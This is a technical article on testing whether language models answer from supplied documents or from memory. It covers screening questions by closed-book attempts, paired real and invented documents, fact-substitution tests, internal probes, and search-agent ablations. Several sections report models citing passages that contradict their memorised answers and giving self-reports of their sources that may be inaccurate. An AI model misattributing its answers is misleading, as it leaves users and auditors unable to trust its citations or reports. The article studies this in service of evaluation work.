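A model that answers a question correctly one time in five has a 41% chance of failing it four times in a row and an 11% chance of failing it ten times in a row. The chance of failing every attempt drops below 5% at 14 attempts. Ten failures in a row rule out only success rates above about 26%, at the 95% confidence level. Ruling out rates above 5% would take 59 failures in a row.

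A tester rarely needs that much certainty about each question. Suppose that 1,000 questions include 500 that the model never answers correctly, 300 that it answers correctly 20% of the time, and 200 that it answers correctly 90% of the time. The next table shows what remains if the tester drops every question that the model answered correctly at least once.

| Attempts | Questions kept | Of these, answered sometimes | Accuracy if asked again |
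|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 760 | 260 | 8.7% |
| 4 | 623 | 123 | 3.9% |
| 10 | 532 | 32 | 1.2% |

The last column shows why the tester needs to ask the kept questions again. The model's accuracy on these questions was zero during screening only because the tester removed every question it got right. Suppose the tester makes one attempt per question, reuses those replies as the "no document" condition, and then adds a useless document. The model answers 8.7% correctly on the new run, so the document appears to raise accuracy by 8.7 points. Asking the kept questions again without the document gives a fresh baseline, which removes this apparent effect.

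Closed-book prompts are short, so ten attempts usually take much less compute than one run with documents. With a limit of zero correct answers, the tester can also stop at the first one. The attempts need some randomness, because without it the same prompt mostly produces the same reply.

A limit of zero correct answers is too strict for multiple-choice questions. A model that guesses at random among four options has a $0.75^{10}$, or 5.6%, chance of getting all ten attempts wrong, so the screen would discard 94% of the questions about which the model knows nothing. The best solution is to remove the options and ask for a written answer. If the options have to stay, the tester can shuffle them, ask each question 20 times, and remove questions with nine or more correct answers. This would remove 4% of the questions on which the model guesses at random and 94% of those it answers correctly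 60% of the time.

### Where to find unknown questions

**Existing question sets** have human-written questions and marked evidence, but screening may leave few usable questions. If GPT-5 mini can answer 67% of a set, the tester must start with about 600 questions to end up with 200. Astaraki and colleagues rejected HotpotQA because they thought its questions had leaked widely into training data. Specialist sets lose far fewer questions. For example, the screen would have removed none of the LOONG level 1 questions, which ask for figures from small companies' filings.

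**Facts newer than the training data** let a tester use real documents about well-known subjects. However, the provider may not publish an exact cut-off date, or may update the model without notice. Many questions about recent facts also have the same answer as before the cut-off, such as who runs a company that has kept its chief executive. The tester should choose facts that have changed, and should still run the closed-book test. The question set also goes out of date, since a later model may have learned the facts in training.

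**Private records**, such as contracts or internal reports, are closest to what many companies want to test. Astaraki and colleagues argue that results on public question sets may not carry over to industrial data that models have never seen. But a model can still guess some private facts correctly. If most contracts of a certain kind have a notice period of 30 days, it can guess "30 days" without having seen any of them. Outsiders can't check results on private data, and the tester needs to know whether the provider may train on the prompts.

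**Invented entities** make most of a model's real-world knowledge useless for answering the question. For example, a tester could write a page about a fictional moon with a diameter of 2,140 kilometres and ask for the diameter. RECON removed 11.8% of its questions, which shows that invention doesn't prevent guessing. Invented text can also be simpler or stranger than real text, so a model may use it differently. If a tester compares invented documents with unrelated real ones, the difference in accuracy may come from the difficulty of the questions rather than what the model knows.

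### Paired real and invented versions

In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) solve this last problem by making fictional versions of real documents. They started with 100 texts, mostly introductions to Wikipedia articles on famous topics such as the Apollo programme, and wrote 12 questions for each. Annotators then marked the names, dates and numbers in each text and wrote rules for replacing them. For example, if 14 casualties consist of 9 injured and 5 dead, the new numbers must also add up.

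A program generated ten versions of each text with invented names and new values. The researchers checked that the names didn't exist on Wikipedia or elsewhere on the web. They also changed phrases that could reveal the original, such as "the greatest sprinter", which might identify a real athlete even without his name. The sentence structure, the questions and the required reasoning stayed the same. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the annotations and questions, but reviewers had to correct almost half of the question-and-answer pairs. The annotation took about 200 hours.

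The questions fall into three equal groups. Answers to "variant" questions change with the replacements, answers to "invariant" questions stay the same, and "refusal" questions have no answer in the text. Nine models answered every question with the document provided. The table shows four of these models, and its last column covers only variant questions that require arithmetic, reasoning about time or some other inference.

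| Model | Real version | Invented version | Fall, all questions | Fall, variant reasoning questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95.7% | 92.3% | 3.4 points | 7.8 points |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 93.7% | 90.3% | 3.4 points | 8.0 points |
| Gemma 4 26B | 87.3% | 85.9% | 1.3 points | 6.5 points |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 80.9% | 75.6% | 5.3 points | 8.1 points |

The overall fall was between 1.3 and 5.3 points for all nine models. It was statistically significant for every model on variant reasoning questions, but for only three on invariant ones. Tighidet and colleagues highlight a maximum fall of 15.7 points, but this comes from one small model, OLMo 3 7B Instruct, on one type of variant question, with a confidence interval from 6.5 to 24.8.

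The models rarely gave a remembered answer. Only 1.0–3.2% of their wrong answers to variant reasoning questions in the invented version matched the real-world fact. The invented names may have prevented the models from recalling the original, so Tighidet and colleagues also tested four models with the real names, changing only the numbers and dates. The rate was still only 2.0–3.2%.

These experiments show how familiarity affects the use of a document that is always present, but they don't directly measure how many answers the models already knew. Tighidet and colleagues assume that models have learned about the real topics because those topics are famous. For one model, they checked whether accuracy fell further when the real names appeared more often in its training data, but found no clear relationship.

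The pairs could nevertheless be very useful for ablation. A tester would run both versions with and without the document, giving four accuracies. Let $R_D$ and $R_0$ be the accuracy on real questions with and without the document, and $F_D$ and $F_0$ the same for the invented ones. The amount by which prior knowledge reduces the measured effect is then approximately

$$(F_D-F_0)-(R_D-R_0) = (R_0-F_0)-(R_D-F_D)$$

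For Claude Sonnet 4.6 on variant reasoning questions, $R_D - F_D$ is 7.8 points. If the model answered 60% of the real questions and 2% of the invented ones without the document, prior knowledge would hide $58 - 7.8 \approx 50$ points of the document's effect. The invented version alone gives a good estimate of what the document can contribute, but slightly understates how well the model would use a familiar document.

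A tester should use only the variant questions to check what the base model can answer without the document. When the document is missing, "cannot be determined" is the correct reply to every refusal question, and some invariant answers may be easy to guess. The prompt also has to change, because the original tells the model to use only the document. As in the experiment by Chen and colleagues, a model that follows this instruction would decline every question and appear unable to answer any of them.

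Future models could memorise any invented set after its release. Tighidet and colleagues included a marker string in the published data so that developers can recognise it, and their program can generate new versions from the same templates. Generating new versions protects the invented answers more than it protects the templates, which a model could learn to recognise.

### What screening distorts

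Removing the questions that the base model can answer skews the sample towards obscure people, small companies and specialist subjects, because models tend to answer correctly about facts that appear often in their training data. The documents about these subjects may be shorter, more technical or harder to find. If a system does poorly on the remaining questions, the documents may be the cause, rather than the model's lack of prior knowledge.

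Screening also raises the share of questions whose official answer is wrong. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 questions have a wrong official answer and the model answers 60% of the others correctly. The model will rarely give the same wrong answer as the key, so nearly all 30 faulty questions pass the screen, along with 388 of the other 970. The share of faulty questions rises from 3% to about 7%. These questions reduce the measured effect of deleting the document, because the grader marks a correct answer wrong whether or not the document is present.

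Such errors are not rare in automatically generated questions. In a sample of 200 RECON questions, the majority judgement of three human annotators matched the official answer on 86.3%, although some of the mismatches may be the annotators' mistakes. A tester should read the questions that the model fails even with the full input. Deleting them all would be quicker, but it would select for success just as screening selects for failure, so the tester would need a fresh run with the document as well.

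A newer version of a model may know answers that an older version does not, so comparing the two on questions chosen because the older one failed them could make the newer one seem less dependent on its documents. To compare them fairly, the tester should use questions that both versions fail, or screen each version separately and accept that the two sets of questions will differ.

A model can also fail a question while knowing part of what it needs, such as the name of a film's director but not her birthplace. Removing the document that supplies the known part then has no effect.

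The chemistry questions suggest that partial knowledge is common. Astaraki and colleagues tested an iterative search system on the questions that each model had failed without documents. Average accuracy was 77.9% when the search found something on every fact needed for the answer, and still 49.2% when it missed at least one of these facts completely. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 lost the least accuracy from missing evidence, which the researchers attribute to these models' knowledge of the subject. A passage may instead have offered a shortcut, or the check for missing evidence may have overlooked something. To detect partial knowledge, the tester can run a closed-book test on each step of a question as well as on the whole.

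Finally, a screened set can show only how a system uses documents when it can't answer without them. The system might miss more of a document's content, or give it less weight, when it already has the answer. A screened set also can't reveal that a document is harmful. If accuracy without documents is close to zero, even a misleading document can't reduce it much further.

### Excluding known questions or reporting them separately

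A tester can instead run the ablation on all the questions and report the known and unknown groups separately. Astaraki and colleagues left known questions out of their analysis of failed searches, but used them to measure how often searching for documents turned a correct answer into a wrong one. On average, this happened to 6.7% of the questions a model had answered correctly without documents. The rate was 14.1% for Mistral Large and 2.7% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

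For Mistral Large, 14.1% is about 54 questions, or 4.6% of the whole set. A tester who excluded the known questions would have missed these losses. But the rates may overstate the harm done by documents, because a model that answers a question correctly half the time may get it right in the closed-book test and wrong in the next run even if no document misled it. Repeating the closed-book test on the same questions would show how many answers change by chance.

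Two groups may not be enough, because the model may answer many questions correctly only some of the time. A tester can give the model ten closed-book attempts at each question, then report separately the questions it never, sometimes and always answers correctly. The following figures are invented for a set of 200 questions, and the accuracy without the document is from a fresh run, not the original ten attempts.

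| Correct closed-book attempts | Questions | Without the document | With the document | Effect of the document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 80 | 1% | 91% | +90 points |
| 1 to 9 of 10 | 30 | 45% | 90% | +45 points |
| 10 of 10 | 90 | 99% | 96% | −3 points |
| All | 200 | 52% | 93% | +41 points |

The pooled effect of 41 points is correct for this mixture of questions, but it doesn't match the effect in any one group. It would be larger for a model that knew less, because there would be less of the dilution described earlier. The separate figures show that the document supplies almost everything the model lacks and may slightly reduce accuracy when the model already has the answer. A fall of 3 points in 90 questions is fewer than three answers, so the tester would need a larger group to be sure that the fall is real.

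Reporting the groups separately requires more runs with documents, and the smallest group determines how many questions the tester needs. Excluding the known questions makes sense when those runs are expensive and the aim is to find out whether the system can get a missing fact from its documents. A test of a product already in use should keep the known questions, in roughly the proportion that users ask them. Otherwise, the test questions would be harder than the ones the product receives.

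## Replacing a fact instead of deleting it

When the model can answer a question without the document, a substitution test can still work where deletion fails. The tester keeps the document but changes the fact it states, so the document and the model's memory give different answers. The tester can then tell from the reply which one the model used.

### How the test works

For the moon example, the tester would do the following:

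1. Ask the question with the original documents and save the answer, "3,475 kilometres".
2. Choose a false value of the same kind and a similar size, such as 3,215 kilometres.
3. Put it in place of the original everywhere in the input, including titles and captions. Change any figure that gives the original away, such as a radius of 1,737.5 kilometres.
4. Ask the question again with everything else held fixed.
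5. Record whether the answer contains the new value, the old value, both or neither.

If the value also appears in the question, the tester has to drop that question, because the model could copy the original from there.

| What the model does | Answer after deleting the documents | Answer after the substitution |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the diameter but follows the documents | 3,475 km | 3,215 km |
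| Knows the diameter and ignores the documents | 3,475 km | 3,475 km |
| Doesn't know the diameter and follows the documents | No correct answer | 3,215 km |

Substitution can separate the first two rows, which deletion can't. The tester must edit both documents A and B. If they edit only A, the new version contradicts both B and the model's memory, so an answer of 3,475 could come from either source.

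It's best to change the value and nothing else. Tighidet and colleagues criticise earlier question sets that used newly generated passages, because rewriting a whole passage can also change the sentence structure, the position of the evidence and the reasoning the question requires. Testing a second false value makes the result more convincing, because if the answer changes to match each value, the first match was not a coincidence. *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026), which tests a way of converting documents into small additions to a model's weights, uses two copies of a passage that differ only in one invented value. A tester could likewise run the moon question once with 3,215 and once with 3,894.

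The method dates from 2021, when Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, introduced it as entity substitution. They replaced the name, date or number that answered a question and counted how often a model repeated the original. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) gives their measure, the memorization ratio, as

$$M_R=\frac{p_o}{p_o+p_s}$$

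where $p_o$ is the number of original answers and $p_s$ the number of substituted ones. Other answers don't count. If a model gives the original 10 times, the substitute 70 times and something else 20 times, the ratio is 10/80, or 12.5%.

Longpre and colleagues found that their model repeated the original answer more often for numbers and dates than for people, places and organisations. When they replaced a number with text, the model gave the original answer at least 83% of the time. A year later, *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) reported ratios below 3.6% on one question set and below 8.5% on another, for a model trained with several passages per question.

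A low ratio can also mean that the model never knew the original answer and so couldn't repeat it. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* makes this point about the lowest ratios it measured. A tester therefore still needs the closed-book test to identify the questions where the document contradicts something the model knows.

### How often cited answers came from memory

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, applied the test to answers with citations. They gave six open models 800 questions from ASQA, a set of factual questions that call for long answers, with five retrieved passages per question. When a number appeared in both the answer and the passages, a program replaced it with a false one throughout the passages and ran the model again. The next table shows how often the model kept the original number, as a share of decided cases (those with a clear result).

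| Model | From memory | 95% confidence interval | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 1.2% | 0.6–2.6% | 6 of 498 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 6.5% | 4.5–9.3% | 27 of 417 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 8.3% | 6.1–11.2% | 38 of 456 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.2% | 6.0–11.2% | 35 of 426 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 13.3% | 10.4–16.9% | 56 of 420 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.7% | 12.6–19.4% | 70 of 446 |

Within the Qwen family, larger models relied on memory more, though the evidence is mainly the gap between the two smallest models and the largest. Size isn't the only factor, since Llama relied on memory at almost twice the rate of the Qwen model closest to it in size.

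The four larger models attached citations to 89–100% of their answers from memory, about as often as to their other answers. In one case, the edited passages gave the date 1866 for the Seljuk Empire, but Qwen2.5 7B wrote that the empire began in 1037 and cited two of these passages. If the passages hadn't been edited, a reader who followed the citations would have found 1037 and had no reason to suspect that the model had answered from memory.

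The test covers only claims with a value that a program can replace. In two other question sets, which ask for explanations and lists, only 132 and 174 of 800 answers contained such a value. Qwen2.5 7B's rates on these sets were 4.5% and 2.4%, but they are based on only four and three answers from memory.

The prompt also affected the results. Qwen2.5 7B's rate on ASQA rose from 5.4% with no example answers in the prompt to 12.6% with four. Varying the number of supplied passages from one to ten had no clear effect.

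### What the edit does to the result

Abbas and colleagues first edited only the text of each passage, not its title. If the title was "2016 Summer Olympics" and the edited text gave the year as 2029, the model could still read the original year in the title, and the program would wrongly record its answer as coming from memory. After they corrected this, the recorded rate of answers from memory fell from 18.7% to 8.2% for Qwen2.5 7B and from 22.3% to 15.7% for Llama. On the other two question sets, it fell from 14.7% to 4.5% and from 16.2% to 2.4%.

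They noticed the error only because reviewers checked the labels. The reviewers disagreed with the program on 18 of 97 cases, and the titles accounted for 15 of those disagreements. Like a missed copy in set removal, the mistake makes an answer seem independent of the documents. A tester can catch it by searching the whole edited prompt for the original value before running the model.

The rate of answers from memory also depends on how far the false date is from the true one. The figures below give this rate at different distances. The main results use the middle distance.

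| Distance from the true date | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|
| 2–5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| 18–40 years | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| 120–200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

A model that rejects 1857 as a film's date is answering sensibly, whichever source it would normally use. Abbas and colleagues concede in an appendix that their measure is better described as "resistance to contradicting evidence". They think the smallest change comes closest to measuring the answer's source.

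In 140 cases, a quarter of its total, Qwen2.5 14B repeated the false value but added that the source seemed wrong. In one example, the passages gave 2029 as the year the last season of *Jersey Shore* aired, and the model repeated the date with a warning that it might be an error. The other models gave such replies at most five times each. The rates above count these replies as following the documents. Excluding them would raise the 14B model's rate from 13.3% to 20.0%.

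The model still objected in 43 cases where the date changed by only two to five years, so implausible dates weren't the only trigger. All six models are small by current standards, so stronger ones may notice edits more often. A tester should count these objections separately, since a model that has recognised a document as false may treat it differently from an ordinary one.

Between 19% and 24% of cases had no result because the answer contained neither the original value nor the replacement. For the 14B model, the published figures imply about 125 such cases out of 545. The model's rate of answering from memory would be 10% if none of these answers came from memory and 33% if all of them did. Neither extreme is likely, but the confidence interval of 10.4–16.9% doesn't include this uncertainty. Some of these answers could be faulty memories, such as a wrong year, which the test can't identify.

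Three graduate students then judged 120 of the 14B model's answers under the corrected procedure, without seeing the program's labels. Their majority view matched the label on 83% of the 116 items that allowed a comparison. In 18 of the 20 mismatches, the program had recorded that the model followed the documents, while the students thought it had answered from memory. In 15 of these, the model had given the false value and objected to it. Pairs of students agreed only 75–81% of the time, so the labels are about as reliable as a careful reader's judgement, though readers can't observe the source of an answer either.

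### What deletion misses on the same claims

Abbas and colleagues also asked Qwen2.5 7B the questions without any passages, which allows a direct comparison between deletion and substitution.

| Could the model produce the value unaided? | Claims | Kept the original value | Followed the false value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 220 | 29 (13.2%) | 191 (86.8%) |
| No | 205 | 6 (2.9%) | 199 (97.1%) |

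For 191 of the 220 known claims, the model adopted the number in the edited passages, even though prior knowledge made it more than four times as likely to answer from memory. Removing all the passages would have left the original value in place for all 220, and a tester might have concluded that the model didn't use the passages for any of them. Screening would have excluded all 191 claims for which the model adopted the edited number.

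The model gave six answers from memory in the second row, although it had failed to produce those values without the passages. A single closed-book attempt can miss knowledge that the model has, and the passages may have given it enough context to recall the answers.

The 87% figure won't hold for every system. *FIDES* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on three sets of questions with edited passages. With ordinary retrieval, the models gave the edited answer in 58–78% of cases. Two of the sets contained only questions on which the models had strong prior knowledge. The scoring required an exact match, so the remaining answers include other kinds of errors as well as answers from memory.

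In principle, an answer from memory should lose little probability when the documents are deleted, so a deletion score might identify such answers without an edit. Abbas and colleagues tested this idea using AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that the score ranks a randomly chosen answer from memory as more likely to come from memory than a randomly chosen answer from the documents, with a tie counting as half. An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

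Leave-one-out scored between 0.541 and 0.667 on the six models. ContextCite, with 64 ablations per claim, was tested only on Qwen2.5 7B, where it scored 0.507. The confidence interval for that score was 0.413 to 0.605, so ContextCite may have been slightly better or slightly worse than chance.

The closed-book test does better than this by itself. If we flag every claim that the model could produce unaided, we flag 29 of the 35 answers from memory and 191 of the 390 others, which gives

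$$\text{AUROC}=\tfrac12\left(1+\tfrac{29}{35}-\tfrac{191}{390}\right)\approx0.67$$

Leave-one-out reached 0.541 on the same model. The closed-book test needs only text, but 87% of the claims it flags are false alarms.

The best methods in the study compared the model's probabilities at the disputed number with and without the passages. They averaged 0.79, but they need token probabilities. On Qwen2.5 7B, the AUROC of one of them fell from 0.776 to 0.651 when it was tested on only the claims the model already knew. The method had mostly detected whether the model knew the fact rather than whether it used that knowledge.

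These results don't show that deletion scores fail at their own task, which is to predict what happens when text is missing.

Abbas and colleagues also tried software that checks whether a passage supports a claim. It did no better than chance at separating answers from memory and answers from the documents. They attribute this to models choosing citations that agree with what they have written. But after the edit, the cited passages contradicted the answers from memory. On Qwen2.5 7B, a cited passage contained the claimed value for none of the 35 answers from memory and for 96.5% of the cited answers from the documents. A simple text search for the value would have separated the two kinds almost perfectly, so the poor result shows that these checkers fail to detect wrong numbers. Their explanation is stronger for ordinary use, where the documents and the model's memory give the same value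 and even a perfect checker would find support for both kinds of answer.

### Reading the source from the model's internal state

Researchers with access to a model's weights can study where its answers come from without planting anything false. In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Brink, Boer and Ulmer trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal state as it begins to answer. They trained it on examples where the answer was only in the passage or only in the model's memory. The probe distinguished the two cases with scores above 0.9 out of 1 on new examples.

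They then applied the probe to questions that the model could answer from either memory or the passage, and it classified 87.1% of the answers as coming from the passage. Qwen2.5 7B followed the edit on a similar share of known claims, 86.8%, but the match may be a coincidence. The questions differ, and the 87.1% is a classifier's estimate when the two sources agree, while the 86.8% comes from counting answers when they disagree.

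The 87.1% can't be checked independently, because nobody knows the correct label when both sources are available. The probe may also react to the answer's presence in the text. When Brink and colleagues placed the correct answer in an unrelated passage, the probe's accuracy dropped to 72.4%. But it still classified 92% of answers as coming from memory when the model received an irrelevant passage, so it wasn't just detecting that a passage was present. Their result makes it more plausible that models often use documents for facts they already know, but a black-box tester can't reproduce it.

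### Asking the model where its answer came from

A tester can ask the model where its answer came from. In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) studied what determines the reply in four open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The models read a one-sentence document, answered a question such as "What is the capital of France?", and then reported whether the answer came from the document or from their own knowledge.

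As a model reads and writes, it stores intermediate calculations for each word and uses them to process later words. Afendulev and colleagues changed these stored calculations after the model had answered but before they asked it about the source of its answer. The model's report of the source never changed, whether they deleted the calculations for the document or replaced them with those for a different document. The model could quote the replacement document, so it evidently didn't produce its report by checking the answer against the text it could now read.

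Next, the researchers copied the stored calculations for the question and answer from another run with the same wording but a different document. Every report changed to match the run they had copied from. On longer passages from Wikipedia, 97–100% did. The report therefore depends on something the model computed while answering. Altering the same kind of internal state during answering often changed which source supplied the answer, so the state affects the answer as well as the report.

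This doesn't establish that the reports are accurate. Afendulev and colleagues kept only runs in which the model gave both the expected answer and the expected report. If the document stated that the capital of France is Paris, the expected report was "context", although the model also knew the fact and might have answered from memory. They acknowledge that the internal state could record that the document contained the answer, that the model used it, or both, and an auditor needs to distinguish these possibilities.

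A substitution test can expose some false reports in a black-box system. If every document gives 3,215 kilometres and the model answers 3,475, a report that the figure came from the documents is wrong. No comparable check exists when the documents and the model's memory agree, and a model that reports its sources accurately when the documents are edited may not do so when they are unedited.

### Does the false fact change the model's behaviour?

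The main objection to the substitution test is that it creates a conflict between the documents and the model's memory that was absent from the original run. Brink and colleagues argue that studies of this kind confuse the source of an answer with the way a model resolves a conflict. For example, a model that normally takes the moon's diameter from the documents may reject a false figure because it conflicts with the one in memory, while a model that normally answers from memory may use the documents only because they now give an unexpected figure.

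To see how much this matters, let $u$ be the share of known claims for which the model originally used the documents. Let $r$ be the chance that it rejects the edit in those cases, and $s$ the chance that it follows the edit when it had originally used memory. If each original answer came from one source or the other, the share $f$ that follows the edit is

$$f=u(1-r)+(1-u)s,\qquad\text{so}\qquad u=\frac{f-s}{1-r-s}$$

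For the 220 known claims, $f$ is 0.868. Different assumptions about $r$ and $s$ lead to very different conclusions about the original answers:

| Rejects the edit after using documents, $r$ | Follows the edit after using memory, $s$ | Originally used the documents, $u$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 87% |
| 10% | 0 | 96% |
| 0 | 60% | 67% |
| 0 | 80% | 34% |

The test measures only $f$, and neither $r$ nor $s$ can be observed directly. The experiment with different dates shows that at least one of $r$ and $s$ depends on the edit. Qwen2.5 7B kept the original date 3.6 times as often after the largest changes as after the smallest, even though the questions and original documents, and therefore $u$, stayed the same.

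A value of 60% for $s$ is plausible. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) first found questions that a model answered the same way across several phrasings. They then showed the model a passage but told it to answer from its own knowledge. OpenAI's closed model GPT-5.2 gave its usual answer 89.2% of the time when the passage agreed with that answer, 33.7% when the passage plausibly disagreed, and 71.8% when the passage made an implausible claim. A plausible passage therefore changed more than half of the answers despite the instruction. These were multiple-choice questions, so the effect may differ when a model writes a cited answer.

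When told to rely only on the passage, the same model scored about 31 points lower with an implausible passage than with one that agreed with the model's own knowledge. Sun and colleagues saw little effect when the task was only to copy a sentence. The prompt also determines which answer is correct. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) notes that the model should give a planted value after "Based on this document" but not after "Based on your own knowledge". A tester should therefore keep the product's own instructions, because changing them would mean testing a different system.

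Small, plausible edits reduce the conflict between the edited text and the model's memory but don't remove it. Repeating the test with values at several distances from the true one shows how strongly the result depends on the edit. The results can't be extrapolated to a distance of zero, because the text and the model's memory then agree, and the tester can't tell from the answer which one the model used. Edits to facts the model doesn't know avoid the conflict, but deletion also works for those facts.

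How much the objection matters depends on why someone runs the test. An auditor may want to know whether a legal assistant will follow a statute amended last month. The amendment contradicts what the model learned in training, just as an edited fact does, so a substitution test with a realistic amendment measures what the auditor wants to know. A publisher seeking payment for an answer the model could have given without the publisher's page has a harder case to make. If editing the page changes the answer, the page can control the answer, but the model may still have produced the original answer from memory.

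## Testing search agents, multi-agent systems and written reasoning

The tests described so far give a system a fixed set of documents and evaluate one answer. Many products now use agents, which work in several steps. An agent is a model that chooses an action, such as a web search or a message to another model, reads the result, and chooses again until it answers. Removing an input early in a run can change everything the agent reads afterwards.

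In the moon example, suppose an agent's first search finds the school handout, document B, which names the astronomy page, document A, as its source. The agent then looks for document A and finds it. Without the handout, the agent may never look for document A, or it may try another search and find a better page. Either way, removing the handout also changes which other documents the agent finds.

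### Editing a recorded run or running it again

The tester can save the full record of the run, delete the handout from it, and ask the model only for a new final answer. Alternatively, the tester can remove the handout and let the agent carry on from that point. Let $x$ be the handout, $Z$ the later inputs in the original run, and $Z'$ the later inputs that the agent collects without the handout. If $Y$ is the accuracy, the two tests measure

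$$\text{edited record: } Y(x,Z)-Y(\varnothing,Z),\qquad \text{rerun: } Y(x,Z)-Y(\varnothing,Z')$$

Suppose accuracy over many questions is 90% in the original runs, 88% after editing the records and 60% after rerunning. The document adds only 2 points to what the later inputs supply, but the system loses 30 points without it because the agent no longer finds those inputs. If the agent found good replacements, accuracy in the reruns might be 89%, and the document would look unimportant even though the original runs depended on it.

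| Test | What stays fixed | Why the answer may survive |
|---|---|---|
| Delete from the record, regenerate the answer | All later searches and messages | The agent's own notes repeat the fact |
| Delete once, continue from there | Everything before the deletion | The agent finds the same page again |
| Block the source for the whole run | The question and instructions | Another page states the fact, or the model knows it |

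An edited record can also describe a situation the system would never have been in. *The Replay Gap* (Gonuguntla, 2026) measured this for a related change, replacing the model partway through a run. Some evaluations estimate how a new model would perform by showing it each step of an old record and scoring its next decision. When the new model instead took over early and continued the run, its first action differed from the record in 73.9% of runs for one direction of the switch and 76.7% for the other. In control runs without a switch, the first action differed in 35.2% and 5.6%. After an early switch, an evaluation based on the old record would score 92–97% of later decisions against a state that never occurs.

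Removing a document is usually a smaller change than replacing the model, so these percentages won't apply to ablation tests. But the control runs are a useful warning, because in one direction about a third of them changed course immediately even though the model wasn't switched.

Continuing from the middle of a run works only if the tester can restore everything that affects what comes next. *The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists what a system must record: the inputs, outputs, versions and side effects of every tool and search call, the contents of stored memory, and each decision about which agent acts next. A random component missing from the record can be drawn again, which adds noise but no bias. If any other part of the state is missing, the comparison isn't guaranteed to be valid.

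Commercial products rarely expose all of this. A tester can still run the task from the beginning many times, with the source available and with it blocked, and compare the averages. This shows the source's average effect across runs, but not its effect on a particular run.

### What search agents know before they search

BrowseComp is a set of 1,266 questions designed to require long web searches. A typical question asks for the name of a learning institution from clues such as a three-day event in 2002 and a graduation ceremony in 2003. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tested how many such questions models can answer without searching. It gave six recent models the questions from BrowseComp and three other sets, with all tools removed. Each model had four attempts per question, and a question counted as answered if any attempt was correct.

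Scores across the 24 combinations of model and question set ranged from 20.4% to 62.0% and averaged 38.9%. On BrowseComp, MiniMax M2.5 scored highest, at 44.5%, and DeepSeek V4 Pro lowest, at 20.4%. A question counted as correct if any of four attempts was correct, which is sensible for screening but overstates how well a model would do in a single attempt. MiniMax's average accuracy per attempt on BrowseComp could be as low as 11%, if it answered each question it got credit for correctly only once in four attempts.

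Search raised MiniMax's score by 28.5 points and DeepSeek's by 49.4. Part of the difference is the dilution described earlier, since MiniMax had failed fewer questions without search and so had less room to improve. Dividing each gain by the share of questions the model failed without search gives 51% for MiniMax and 62% for DeepSeek, so DeepSeek still benefited more. This calculation assumes that search never makes a model fail a question it had answered correctly without it.

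### Blocking the evidence

The next experiment shows that the assumption can be badly wrong. BrowseComp-Plus combines questions from BrowseComp with a fixed library of documents and labels showing which documents support each answer. The researchers removed every supporting document from the search index and kept the irrelevant documents and the "hard negatives", which look relevant but don't help. The agents could search as usual but could never find evidence for the right answer.

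| Model | No tools | Search with the evidence blocked |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5% | 8.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.5% | 2.3% |
| GLM 5.1 | 23.3% | 9.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 22.5% | 7.0% |
| GLM 5.0 | 21.3% | 7.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 19.7% | 2.8% |
| Average | 26.1% | 6.2% |

Every model did worse with a useless search tool than with no tool. MiniMax failed at least 36.5% of all the questions when search was blocked, even though it could answer those same questions without the tool in one of four attempts. A low score with the evidence removed therefore doesn't show that the model didn't know the answer.

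The researchers argue that agents use search mainly to confirm their guesses, so they drop a correct guess when they find no support for it, and the hard negatives lead them to a wrong one. This is plausible, but the two conditions also had different instructions. The closed-book instructions were to make a best educated guess and commit to a candidate that fitted most of the clues. For most of the models, the search instructions were to provide cross-checked evidence and avoid unsupported speculation. In the earlier experiment with GPT-5 mini, a change of instructions alone raised accuracy on Wikipedia questions from 0 to 67%. An agent that finds nothing and declines to answer may therefore be following its instructions.

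"System minus evidence" and "model alone" are therefore different baselines, and the choice between them can greatly change how much the evidence appears to add. If MiniMax answered 70% of the questions with the full library, the evidence would add 62 points over the blocked search but only 25.5 points over the model alone. A company worried about losing access to a publisher's pages needs the first figure, because its agent would keep searching without them, while a company deciding whether to pay for search at all needs the second.

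Prior knowledge usually makes a document look less important in a test with fixed documents, but it can make evidence look more important in a test of a search agent. If removing the evidence makes the agent abandon an answer it already knew, the lost answer counts towards the measured effect of the evidence.

A tester can find out where the answers go by changing one thing at a time:

| Condition | Instructions | What a search returns |
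|---|---|---|
| Model alone | Give a best guess | No search tool |
| Empty search | Normal search instructions | No results |
| Irrelevant search | Normal search instructions | Irrelevant documents |
| Blocked search | Normal search instructions | Irrelevant documents and hard negatives |
| Full search | Normal search instructions | The whole library |

A large fall between the first two rows would suggest that the instructions or the search procedure caused it, and a fall between the third and fourth would suggest that the hard negatives did. The tester should also repeat the blocked search, adding an instruction to give a best guess if the search fails. It also helps to count refusals separately from wrong answers, because an agent misled by a hard negative should give a wrong answer that appears in one of those documents.

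### Where the search queries come from

*LiveBrowseComp* traced the key information in each of the agents' search queries to where it first appeared. For every model, more than half of the queries contained information that first appeared in the model's own reasoning rather than in a search result. The share rose above 60% in later rounds.

They also checked how often the models used supporting evidence after a search returned it. They counted evidence as used if it appeared in the model's reasoning or final answer within the next three rounds. The rates were 32.2% for DeepSeek v3.2, 31.5% for Kimi K2.5, 30.8% for MiniMax M2.5 and 24.7% for GLM 5.1.

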